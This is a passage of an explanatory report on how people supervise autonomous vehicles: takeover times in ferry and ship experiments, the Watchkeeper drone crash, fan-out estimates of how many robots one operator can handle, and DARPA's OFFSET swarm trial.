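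Making a vehicle more reliable may not reduce the number of failures its operator misses if the operator also becomes less attentive. Suppose a vehicle fails ten times a year and its operator catches nine of the failures. Engineers then improve it so that it fails only twice a year, but the operator, who now rarely sees a failure, catches only one. The operator still misses one failure a year. In practice, the improvement may well outweigh the loss of attention, but nobody can tell from the vehicle's failure rate alone.

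### Skills that nobody practises

Manual skill declines without use, and automation leaves operators few occasions to use it. Bainbridge pointed out that operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which may require unusual actions. They then need more skill than ordinary operation required, although they have had less practice. Simulators help, but Bainbridge noted that they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

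Porathe doubts that remote operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could control a vessel fully by hand. He suggests they set a heading and speed, or drag waypoints on a chart, with a joystick for emergencies. This is still supervisory control, but at a lower level. The operator no longer has to make the fine movements but still has to judge whether a loaded ship can make the turn in the wind at the time, a skill that also came from practice.

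### An experiment with a virtual ferry

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested several of these ideas together in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). They asked 32 people to supervise simulated autonomous ferries from a control room. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Each participant dealt with two emergencies. The automation detected the first problem and handed over control, but the participant had to detect the second.

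The team varied five factors. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) then used collision data from the NTNU laboratory to calculate how each factor affected the time until people took control. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

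| Factor | Conditions | Result in Veitch and colleagues | p-value for takeover time in Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group was better | 0.99 |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance | 0.16 |
| Number of ferries | One or three | Worse with three | 0.035 |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 | below 0.0001 |
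| Decision support | On or off | Worse without it | 0.007 |

The collision scenario used a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a canal in Trondheim. When another boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left it in the path of a second boat, which was approaching at about 5 knots. The second boat started either 20 or 60 seconds away (about 51 or 154 metres) and hit the ferry if the operator did nothing.

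With 60 seconds available, everyone took control before a collision, however many ferries they had and whether or not they received a warning. With 20 seconds, the results varied widely:

| With 20 seconds available | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% in time | 75% in time |
| Three ferries | 75% in time | 0% in time |

Averaged over the cells, moving from one ferry to three lowered the share of timely takeovers from 87.5 to 37.5 per cent, and removing the warning lowered it by the same amount. These effects are very large, but they come from very few people. If the groups were equal in size, each cell had four participants, and "75 per cent" means three of them. Cheng and colleagues' figures also do not quite agree, since the percentages imply six late takeovers but the text reports ten collisions before takeover. It is safer to rely on the pattern than on the exact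 numbers.

The p-value for available time also needs careful interpretation. People with 60 seconds can wait before they take control, so takeover times would differ even if people were just as capable under pressure. The better evidence is that some people failed with 20 seconds and none failed with 60.

Participants with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch, with fifteen boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten, so either the number of ferries or the traffic could have lowered their performance. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports a trial in which a Norwegian centre supervised three cargo ships at once for the first time. How many vehicles one person can handle also depends on many other factors, including how long each vehicle can operate without help.

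Even operators who took control in time sometimes did so with another boat very close by. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both other boats were further away than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres, when the operator took control. In their statistical model, the probability of an adequate takeover was 69 per cent with 60 seconds available and 20 per cent with 20 seconds.

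### What the boredom result means

Veitch and colleagues found only minor differences between operators who had monitored a quiet screen for 30 minutes and those who had monitored it for five, although the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found suggests the first group should do clearly worse. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, monitoring time had no significant effect on how quickly people took over. It did affect how close the other boats were at takeover and whether the operator had a plan, but mainly in combination with the time available. Among the cases that their model predicted would fail both at takeover and afterwards, 55 per cent had the shorter monitoring period, whereas boredom should cause more failures after the longer one.

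This result is evidence against the idea that half an hour of quiet monitoring leaves an operator unable to respond, but we can infer much less from it about a night shift. The longer condition ended at about the point when Mackworth's volunteers had begun to perform markedly worse, and a canal with moving boats gives people more to look at than a blank dial. The handover always came before the takeover, so participants had already been through one emergency when they had to detect a problem themselves. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly one standard deviation.

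The results still suggest that staffed control rooms should start with early warnings, fewer vehicles per person and more time to respond, which made a greater difference than preventing half an hour of boredom. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment with people supervising a vehicle through a 36-hour dive.

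The tie between gamers and navigators does not settle whether navigators lose skills they stop using, because these navigators were still working on ferries. Both groups were also new to supervising this ferry from shore. A test of skill loss would have to compare navigators who still handle ships with navigators who stopped years ago.

### From the alert to effective control

*Takeover time* runs from the alert until the operator has effective control. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Pressing the button for manual control only begins the last step, because the vehicle still has to receive an order and respond.

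Porathe says that whether designers should allow an operator six seconds or six minutes to take over depends on how complex the situation is and how far out of the loop the operator is. A watch officer who has been following an encounter from the bridge may need seconds, while an operator who has been busy with a different vessel probably needs minutes.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that an operator already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to take over. As a substitute for taking over an autonomous ship, the team used the situation where a junior officer calls the captain to the bridge, since the captain must then take over a ship that has been running without him. They asked 47 experienced captains, all men, how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions.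 The average estimate was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, and the longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes respectively.

The captains also recalled their most stressful event, in which they needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. In their most recent event, they needed 3.2 minutes and had 10.3. They responded no faster when they had less time, perhaps because they found out how urgent a call was only when they arrived. The correlation between their estimates and their experience was almost exactly zero.

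These figures are recollections, not measurements, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would not have to make. But the captains had an officer there to explain the problem. In their most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An uncrewed ship has no officer on the bridge, so its operator has to start with the alarms.

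Suppose an uncrewed ship is sailing through polar waters at 10 knots (5.14 metres per second) when its radar detects a large piece of ice one nautical mile (1,852 metres) ahead. If the ship does not change course, it will hit the ice in six minutes. Takeover takes three minutes in this example, close to the captains' average for emergencies. The division of this time into four parts is an assumption, and the example ignores the link delay.

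| Stage | What the operator does | Duration | Time since alert | Distance to the ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looks up from work on another ship | 20 s | 20 s | 1,749 m |
| Understanding | Finds the right ship, identifies the echo, checks traffic and depth | 110 s | 130 s | 1,183 m |
| Deciding | Chooses a side on which to pass | 30 s | 160 s | 1,029 m |
| Acting | Takes control and orders the turn | 20 s | 180 s | 926 m |

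If the ship needs 400 metres to turn clear, the operator must order the turn within 282 seconds of the alert. The operator in the table has 102 seconds to spare. However, nine of the 47 captains estimated that they would need five minutes in an emergency, which would make the order 18 seconds too late. Small pieces of ice can be hard to see on radar in rough water. If the radar detects the ice at half a mile, the ship would hit it just as a three-minute takeover ended.

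A louder alarm would save at most 20 seconds here, because the operator spends more than half the time understanding the situation. A warning that names the ship and the probable hazard could save much more, if it is correct. The ship could also slow down as soon as it raises the alert, which would give the operator more time in every row of the table.

Operators can take longer to decide for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Aarset (2026), in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, reports that two NTNU researchers, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, have asked whether penalties for taking control of an autonomous vessel could influence safety decisions. The question is still open, but it is worth asking because an operator who expects to have to justify every intervention has a reason to wait. In the example, the operator has less than two minutes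 to spare.

Operators need a working data link to take over remotely. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied the remote navigation of inland vessels and concluded that a complete loss of the data connection remains a critical risk. Unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as holding a safe position by itself, MARIN wants a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time. Keeping an operator aboard is not an option for a vehicle under ice or on a battlefield, so it must have a reliable fallback.

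### The Watchkeeper accident

Operators can also take over quickly and make things worse. Watchkeeper is a British surveillance drone that two pilots fly from a ground control station. One monitors the aircraft's systems and the other concentrates on reconnaissance. On 13 June 2018, pilots were training with it at West Wales Airport. During the fourth flight, the two pilots shared the control station with an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the log. According to Lynch and colleagues, the first pilot decided to land earlier than planned because of strong crosswind gusts, which the crew thought might force the aircraft to abort several landing attempts.

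According to the Defence Safety Authority's investigation, the aircraft touched down, but its automatic landing system did not register contact with the ground and aborted the landing. Meanwhile, the aircraft had moved off the runway onto the grass. The first pilot saw the grass in the camera picture and cut the engine to stop the aircraft, but it was already climbing for another attempt. Without power, it came down and hit a tree.

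The picture of the grass was genuine and fitted a familiar kind of accident, an aircraft running off a runway. The picture did not make clear that this aircraft was leaving the ground again. A pilot on board would have felt the climb, but the crew in the control station had to learn of it from their screens, and the most striking thing on the screens at that moment supported the wrong explanation. Boredom does not explain the accident, since landing is among the busiest parts of a flight and five people were present. The pilot also did not trust the automation too much.

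To understand the pilot's choice, Lynch and colleagues used the *perceptual cycle model*, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In this model, people's expectations direct what they look for and do, and what they then perceive confirms or changes those expectations. The team drew one cycle for what the crew did and another for what the crew should have done. After comparing the two, they stressed situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface design. An analysis of a single accident cannot show how much each of these contributed, but this one explains better than the label "pilot error" why cutting the engine seemed sensible to a competent person at the time.

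Errors of judgement or decision made up about a fifth of the causal factors in 68 accidents involving uncrewed United States military aircraft between 2011 and 2014, according to a review cited by Lynch and colleagues. The review classed 38 per cent of the causal factors as unsafe acts, and 53 per cent of those acts as errors of judgement or decision. Lynch and colleagues say that investigators should treat such a label as a starting point and then find out why the error occurred.

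Ship operators usually have more time than drone pilots because ships move more slowly, although a heavy ship has to begin its turn much earlier. The Watchkeeper crew noticed something and acted on it within moments, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. If the pilot had left the controls alone, the automation would probably have continued the climb and tried the landing again.

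## How many vehicles can one person supervise in theory?

The Watchkeeper crew had five people in the control station to look after one aircraft. Armies, survey companies and rescue services would like one person to supervise many vehicles instead. To plan for this, they need to know how many vehicles one person can handle. The usual starting point is an estimate called *fan-out*.

### Neglect time and interaction time

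*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, uses the example of a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its operator sets until it meets a rock or a tree, and then stops. On average, the longer such a robot goes without attention, the less effective it becomes. *Neglect time* is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. It depends on what people decide is acceptable as well as on the vehicle. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring the vehicle back to acceptable performance.

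Each vehicle goes through a cycle of neglect and interaction that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator only for the IT part. Its share of the operator's time is therefore IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each vehicle needs 2 minutes of attention and can then work alone for 10 minutes. The operator attends to the first vehicle from minute 0 to minute 2 and has 10 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time to attend to five more vehicles. The operator then returns to the first vehicle at minute 12. Fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six vehicles.

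Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the result to 11. Slowing the vehicle down is an easy way to lengthen neglect time, because the vehicle then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich point out that this does not help if the aim is to arrive quickly, though it might suit a vehicle that is studying the rocks and trees on its way.

Four of these vehicles would keep an operator busy for 67 per cent of the time, five for 83 per cent and six for all of it. According to earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite in work discussed below, people perform significantly worse once they are busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. A cautious planner would therefore assign at most four vehicles, even before allowing for other problems.

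### Measuring activity instead of neglect

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long because, as videotapes showed, users redirected a robot when they saw a dead end coming and often gave it short goals, not trusting it with longer ones.

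Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives its next command. They could measure it from a record of actual use. Unlike neglect time, it includes any period when the robot is working while the operator watches or instructs it. A car is active for the whole of a journey, for example, but its driver can hardly neglect it at all. The two times are related by

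AT = O × IT + NT

where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working. Fan-out is then AT/IT. If the vehicle in the example continues working while it receives instructions, its activity time is 12 minutes and fan-out is six, as before. If it stops and waits for them, activity time is 10 minutes and fan-out is five. The operator can still attend to six vehicles in turn, but only five are working at any moment.

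Interaction time is harder to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. The operator has to choose a robot, recall what it was doing and work out a solution before entering a command. Olsen and Wood therefore estimated interaction time indirectly. They gave people 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and took the average number active as the fan-out. They then divided activity time by fan-out to get interaction time. If the formula is right, the result should depend on the interface and not on how intelligent the robots are.

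Eight people competed for prize money in eight mazes each, using three types of robot through the same interface. Earlier volunteers, whose pay did not depend on results, often had not tried very hard.

| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out | Activity time | Calculated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer to the goal | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
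| Plans a path around obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The interaction figures did not differ significantly, which supports the formula. It did not hold in other races. When the bouncing robots ran more slowly, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44, but the interaction figure also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. An interaction time measured with one or two vehicles is therefore likely to be too short for a team of ten.

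### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

In the basic formula, the operator reaches every vehicle at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay. A vehicle may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs anything. Their equation is

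FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

where WT is the sum of both kinds of waiting. The time a vehicle spends in difficulty while the operator is already working on it counts as interaction time. With 10 minutes of neglect, 2 of interaction and 3 of waiting, fan-out is 10/(2 + 3) + 1. The operator's capacity has fallen from six vehicles to three.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack enemy air defences. Most participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated such drones in service. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of the display, which ranged from a plain table of times to automation that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

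Queueing delays averaged 35 seconds, and delays because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Typically, the operator forgot to attack a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Total waiting time also included interactions, which took 82 seconds on average. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of this total in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

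When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into their equation, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The smallest reduction came with the most automated display, so even operators who only had to veto actions lost track of vehicles. One display highlighted future periods of high workload and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help at the time, and the estimates suggest they could not control even the four they had.

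The percentages are rough because only three people used each display. The team also calculated the capacities without varying the number of drones, so it didn't test whether people could handle that many. But the finding that operators lose far more time to unnoticed problems than to queues fits the ferry experiment at NTNU, where an early warning made a big difference to people supervising three vessels. Working faster would shorten the queues but would not help with problems that operators haven't noticed.

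### When vehicles need help at irregular times

Fan-out is calculated from averages, which do not show when several vehicles need help at once. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning a task with a test tube needed 42 seconds of human intervention in 1,365 seconds. Ten such robots would occupy a shared operator for 31 per cent of the time, but the paper warns that this average sets no limit on simultaneous alerts or on how long a robot might wait.

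A standard queueing model shows how much irregular timing matters. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 10 and 2 minutes, and that the operator helps vehicles in the order they request it. We also assume that the operator notices every request immediately, so vehicles wait only while the operator is helping others.

| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Vehicles working unattended |
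|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 7 | 88% | 3.9 min | 4.4 |

With six vehicles, the average wait is almost the 3 minutes of the earlier example, even though the operator has not overlooked anything. Using this wait in the equation gives a fan-out of three. But vehicles in a team of three wait only 0.8 minutes, so cutting the team to three would go too far. With four vehicles, the wait is 1.3 minutes and the calculated fan-out is also four, so the result matches the team size. Anyone who uses the equation therefore has to measure the wait in a team of about the size they intend to run.

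The order in which the operator helps vehicles also affects their total downtime. If two vehicles ask for help at once, one needing 10 minutes and the other 5, helping the 10-minute vehicle first puts them out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Helping the 5-minute vehicle first reduces the total to 20. Mau and Dolan developed a rule for putting short jobs first while also allowing for when each request arrived, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*.

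In simulations with 25 robots and a neglect time of 180 units, the rule made little difference when all jobs took about 15 units. The operator completed 11.6 jobs within one neglect period, compared with 10.9 on a first-come, first-served basis. When the jobs averaged 5, 25 or 45 units, the operator completed 11.1 with the rule and 6.6 on a first-come, first-served basis. Dividing the neglect time by the average interaction time predicts 7.2 for this mix.

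The rule reaches this high count by doing the quick jobs first, so the result does not mean that an operator could keep 11 such robots going indefinitely. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long jobs may wait a very long time. The rule also requires each robot to have accurate information about how long its job will take, and it treats all jobs as equally important, though a vehicle wedged in rubble may well need the longest help and be the least able to wait.

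In simulations at Carnegie Mellon University, Mau and Dolan (2007) found that the largest team a person could manage always equalled or exceeded fan-out. In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, they therefore regard fan-out as a lower bound on the maximum team size in practice. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found that the maximum depends on the scheduling method and on how much neglect and interaction times vary.

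Cummings and Mitchell, by contrast, consider fan-out too high. The table suggests how both views can be right. With six vehicles, irregular timing leaves the operator idle for 19 per cent of the time, and a seventh vehicle would fill some of the gaps. It would raise the average number of vehicles working by about a third of a vehicle, but requests would wait a minute longer on average. If a waiting vehicle simply stops, as a survey robot on firm ground might, the seventh is worth having provided it is cheap. But even six are too many if a vehicle may drift into danger while it waits. The Carnegie Mellon finding concerns the amount of work done, and is of little use for vehicles that cannot safely wait.

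### A test with two to eight robots

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared several predictions with how people actually performed. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from an unknown maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying every robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

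The number of objects brought out rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. The larger teams brought out only about three more objects than pairs of robots did, although they reached some deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots, with a clear jump in losses between teams of four and teams of six. Teams of four to six scored best.

None of the four prediction methods consistently gave that answer. The basic fan-out formula predicted larger teams when the measurements came from people supervising more robots. People with two robots had time to spare, so they kept changing the robots' routes, and every intervention ended a period of neglect. People with eight left the robots alone for much longer. Neglect time therefore depended heavily on how much else the operator had to do, although it is supposed to be a property of the robot. The formula gave reasonable answers only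 when Crandall and Cummings used data from teams of six or eight robots, so a planner would need to try out a large team before predicting how large the team should be.

The equation with waiting times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low, possibly because it counts queueing twice. While one vehicle waits in the queue, the operator is helping another, and the equation already includes that work as interaction time. This overlap may not occur when a vehicle waits unnoticed, because the operator may be doing nothing useful during that time.

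### Mixed teams, shared tasks and unfamiliar ground

The formula also assumes that all vehicles are alike. In a mixed team, the safest method is to add up each vehicle's share of the operator's time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulated a team with neglect times of 30 seconds for a surface vessel, 60 for a surveillance drone and 120 for a drone relaying communications. Each needed 10 seconds of interaction. Their shares are 25, 14 and 8 per cent, or 47 per cent in total. Averaging the neglect times first would give only 38 per cent, because the relay drone's long neglect time would raise the average and understate how often the vessel needs help.

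Operators of mixed teams also lose time when they switch between different kinds of vehicles or tasks and have to remember how each one works. In simulations by Nehme and Cummings, teams performed worse the busier the operator was, with a correlation of −0.90. Nehme and Cummings built part of this relationship into the model by assuming that very busy operators take longer to notice a vehicle, so the figure is not independent evidence of how people behave.

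Vehicles may also depend on each other. Crandall and Cummings restricted their analysis to robots with independent tasks, but if a relay robot in a mine fails, every robot beyond it may lose contact at the same time. Cooperation between vehicles can also make supervision easier. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* distinguishes operators who command robots individually from a commander who gives a single order to the whole team. Giving one order to 20 vehicles takes far less time than giving 20 orders. This is how one person could supervise about 100 robots in a field trial, more than anyone could manage by helping each robot in turn.

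The least realistic assumption in an extreme environment is that anyone knows the neglect time in advance. When Olsen and Wood reduced the share of obstacles in their mazes from 35 to 22 per cent, fan-out for the planning robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1, with the same robots and interface. A team sent into a collapsed tunnel cannot know beforehand which of these mazes the tunnel will resemble. If the vehicles in the first example could work alone for 4 minutes instead of 10, one person could handle three instead of six. It is better to plan for the shortest plausible neglect time and add vehicles once the ground proves easy.

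A slow link also reduces the number of vehicles one person can supervise. If the operator of an underwater vehicle has to wait 4 minutes for a photograph before giving a 2-minute answer, the interaction takes 6 minutes and fan-out drops from 6 to 2.7. The operator could attend to another vehicle while waiting, but would then have to recall the first vehicle's situation when the photograph arrived. If the vehicles share one acoustic channel, their photographs also have to queue.

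### Choosing which vehicle to help

In the maze experiment, Crandall and Cummings estimated how often operators chose the robot that most needed attention. Operators did so less often as the number of robots grew. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) investigated whether a computer could choose better.

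They first studied 16 people on the same maze task. Those with eight robots could have left two outside and scored as well as they did with six, but only three did so. Most sent too many robots into the maze, then spent the last minute hurrying them out carrying nothing. The team used data from these sessions to build a model that calculated the best order for attending to robots in each minute of the mission. The model predicted that following this order would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points.

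Twelve new participants then each tried three versions of the interface. They chose robots themselves in the first, the computer highlighted its recommendations in the second, and the computer chose for them in the third. The predicted gain did not appear, and automatic selection gave the lowest average score, although the differences between the versions were not statistically significant. Operators took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction when the computer chose than when they chose themselves. Choosing a robot had evidently helped them understand its situation, and without that step they apparently had to work out each time why they were looking at it.

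The model also failed because someone had upgraded the computer between the two studies. The new mouse wheel scrolled faster, so people needed 15 seconds instead of 20 to find a city on the map. Since this small change invalidated the original predictions, changes in currents, visibility or terrain can do so too.

Participants found automatic selection less demanding, but two-thirds liked it least. Two-thirds liked the highlighted recommendations best, although participants followed them only about 60 per cent of the time. Some said the highlighting had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them. This seems right for vehicles in places nobody has modelled well, provided the operator can see why the computer recommends a vehicle.

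### Adding a second operator

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, tested how much a second supervisor adds. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, searching a simulated area for explosives. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and the others had those six plus eight mine-clearing robots. Both members of a pair could command any robot, and they communicated by text message.

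People working in pairs each controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. With the six bomb-searching robots, a single operator kept 3.5 active on average, while a pair kept 4.4 active between them, only about a quarter more. Part of the drop per person was unavoidable, since two people sharing six robots cannot average more than three each. But the number per person fell by a similar proportion when there were 14 robots to share.

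The operators also ran short of useful work. Six robots had only five buildings to search, so a further active robot would often have had nowhere useful to go. Most mines lay near the entrances, and once the operators had found those, the rest were harder to find and less important. After 20 minutes, single operators had found 28 mines on average and pairs had found 30.5. Both limits came from the task, and a larger area might have given the second person more to do.

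Pairs found more mines when one member concentrated on them, although nobody had assigned roles. The correlation between this specialisation and the number of mines found was 0.89. Agreeing who does what also takes effort. In this experiment, the two operators could send a robot conflicting orders, and it followed the latest one.

The second person did provide spare attention. In the version with both types of robot, members of pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Whetten and colleagues then simulated how spare attention might affect performance. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one fully occupied operator with ten, even after a 20 per cent deduction for communication. This result depends on their assumption that extra attention improves a robot's performance before it needs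 help. For dangerous missions, though, spare attention may be the best reason to add a second operator, who can watch the other vehicles while a colleague deals with an emergency.

### Productive vehicles can still be in danger

Fan-out was designed to measure how much work people can get out of a team of robots. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, a robot counted as active while it moved, and robots never crashed. Olsen and Goodrich had already noted that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An underwater vehicle misled by plausible but wrong sonar readings sends no request for help, so its neglect time appears long. A vehicle that fails to recognise its own problems can therefore raise the calculated fan-out.

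While Ran was out of reach under the ice, its operators had no oversight of it, and it took up none of their attention. A calculation based only on demand on their time would therefore set no limit on how many such vehicles they could supervise.

An operator has to look at each vehicle often enough to notice danger in time. In the first example, with six vehicles, each goes unattended for 10 minutes at a time. Suppose a fault raises no alarm and becomes irreversible after 3 minutes, but the operator would recognise and correct it immediately on looking. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point in those 10 minutes, the operator will be in time only if it begins in the last three. Seven out of ten such faults would therefore destroy the vehicle, even if the operator kept exactly to the schedule that fan-out allows.

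A person may therefore be able to keep more vehicles working than they can keep safe. In the maze experiment, teams of six robots collected more objects than teams of four but also lost more robots, so the best team size depended on how much a robot was worth. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit when six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones on a three-dimensional map. The pilots maintained situation awareness with five to ten drones. With more, they increasingly waited for the system to report a problem before reacting. The study simulated building inspections in a well-mapped city, so the limit is probably lower where the surroundings are unknown and the vehicles' own warnings are less reliable.

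An emergency with one vehicle also leaves the others unwatched. For automated road vehicles, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites an earlier study of how many additional operators a centre needs for the remaining vehicles when one requires a takeover. In the six-vehicle example, a 10-minute emergency would keep the operator from attending to the other five, and all of them would reach the end of their neglect time before it was over. The centre then needs either a second person free to take them or vehicles that can wait safely.

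## What happened when one person supervised a large team in the field?

In November 2021, a person in a virtual-reality headset directed dozens of drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. This was the final exercise of OFFSET, a robot-swarm programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title question with an emphatic yes.

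Two months earlier, DARPA had held the final of its Subterranean Challenge, in which one person supervised a handful of robots in tunnels and caves and often lost contact with them. A researcher on one competing team thought monitoring even five robots was too much for one person.

### Commanding a swarm by tactics

The OFFSET commander worked on the second floor of a cinder-block building, out of sight of the vehicles. A headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn and resize. Each vehicle appeared as a symbol, and pointing at it brought up the vehicle's battery level, contact status, current task and planned route. The commander had no live video. The team had tried video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, the network had little spare capacity, and vehicles were often out of contact.

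The commander mostly gave orders, called *tactics*, to groups. A tactic might be to survey the outside of a particular building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task automatically. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan that bundled many tactics into phases, each of which the commander could start with a single action. On 16 November, a plan with eight tactics launched the first wave of vehicles within seconds. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

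The vehicles searched the town for printed square codes that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosive devices. Some codes came with radio beacons that could take a vehicle out of the exercise. Software could read the codes easily, and Adams and colleagues accept that recognising real objects might lead to more errors and more work for the commander.

### How large the swarm was

The team had planned a fleet of at least 250 vehicles for the final exercise, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) puts the actual number at 183, with 44 ground robots and 139 drones. The table covers the eight mock-town shifts for which Adams and colleagues have workload data. Two commanders, here called A and B, took turns. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week, so their results may not apply to newcomers.

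| Shift in November | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Share of estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th, morning | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, afternoon | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, morning | A | 93, later none | 118, later 80 | 0.5% |
| 16th, morning | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | B | 118, then none, then 81 | None, then up to 125, then 30 | 6.1% |
| 17th, afternoon | A | 31 | None | 0% |
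| 18th, morning | B | 27 | None | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | A and B | 140 | 50 | 0% (A only) |

The vehicle numbers come from the briefing before each shift, and some do not add up. On the 14th, for example, 8 ground robots and 78 drones are listed as 93 vehicles. The numbers also cover the vehicles available, not those the commander sent out. On the 16th, B had 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The number deployed passed 100 only after the team added simulated vehicles, and reached 103 over the whole shift. On the 17th, network failures kept most of the 118 real vehicles on the ground, and the swarm of more than 100 that B later commanded was simulated. On the afternoon of the 18th, 140 real vehicles were available, but A and B divided the town between them.

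In the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, no commander working alone had 100 real robots active at once. The simulated vehicles responded to the same commands as the real ones and looked almost the same in the headset, so they are a reasonable test of whether one person can give orders to that many. But they always carried out their tasks and never blocked one another, so they reveal little about how well a commander can deal with problems.

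### What 3 per cent overload means

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100 and counted scores of 60 or more as overload. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured background noise. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload, which the researchers combined with a figure for visual workload.

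Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload. Counting each estimate as five seconds, that is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The total includes four shifts held in a hotel conference room because of rain, using only simulated vehicles. Without those shifts, the share is 2.9 per cent.

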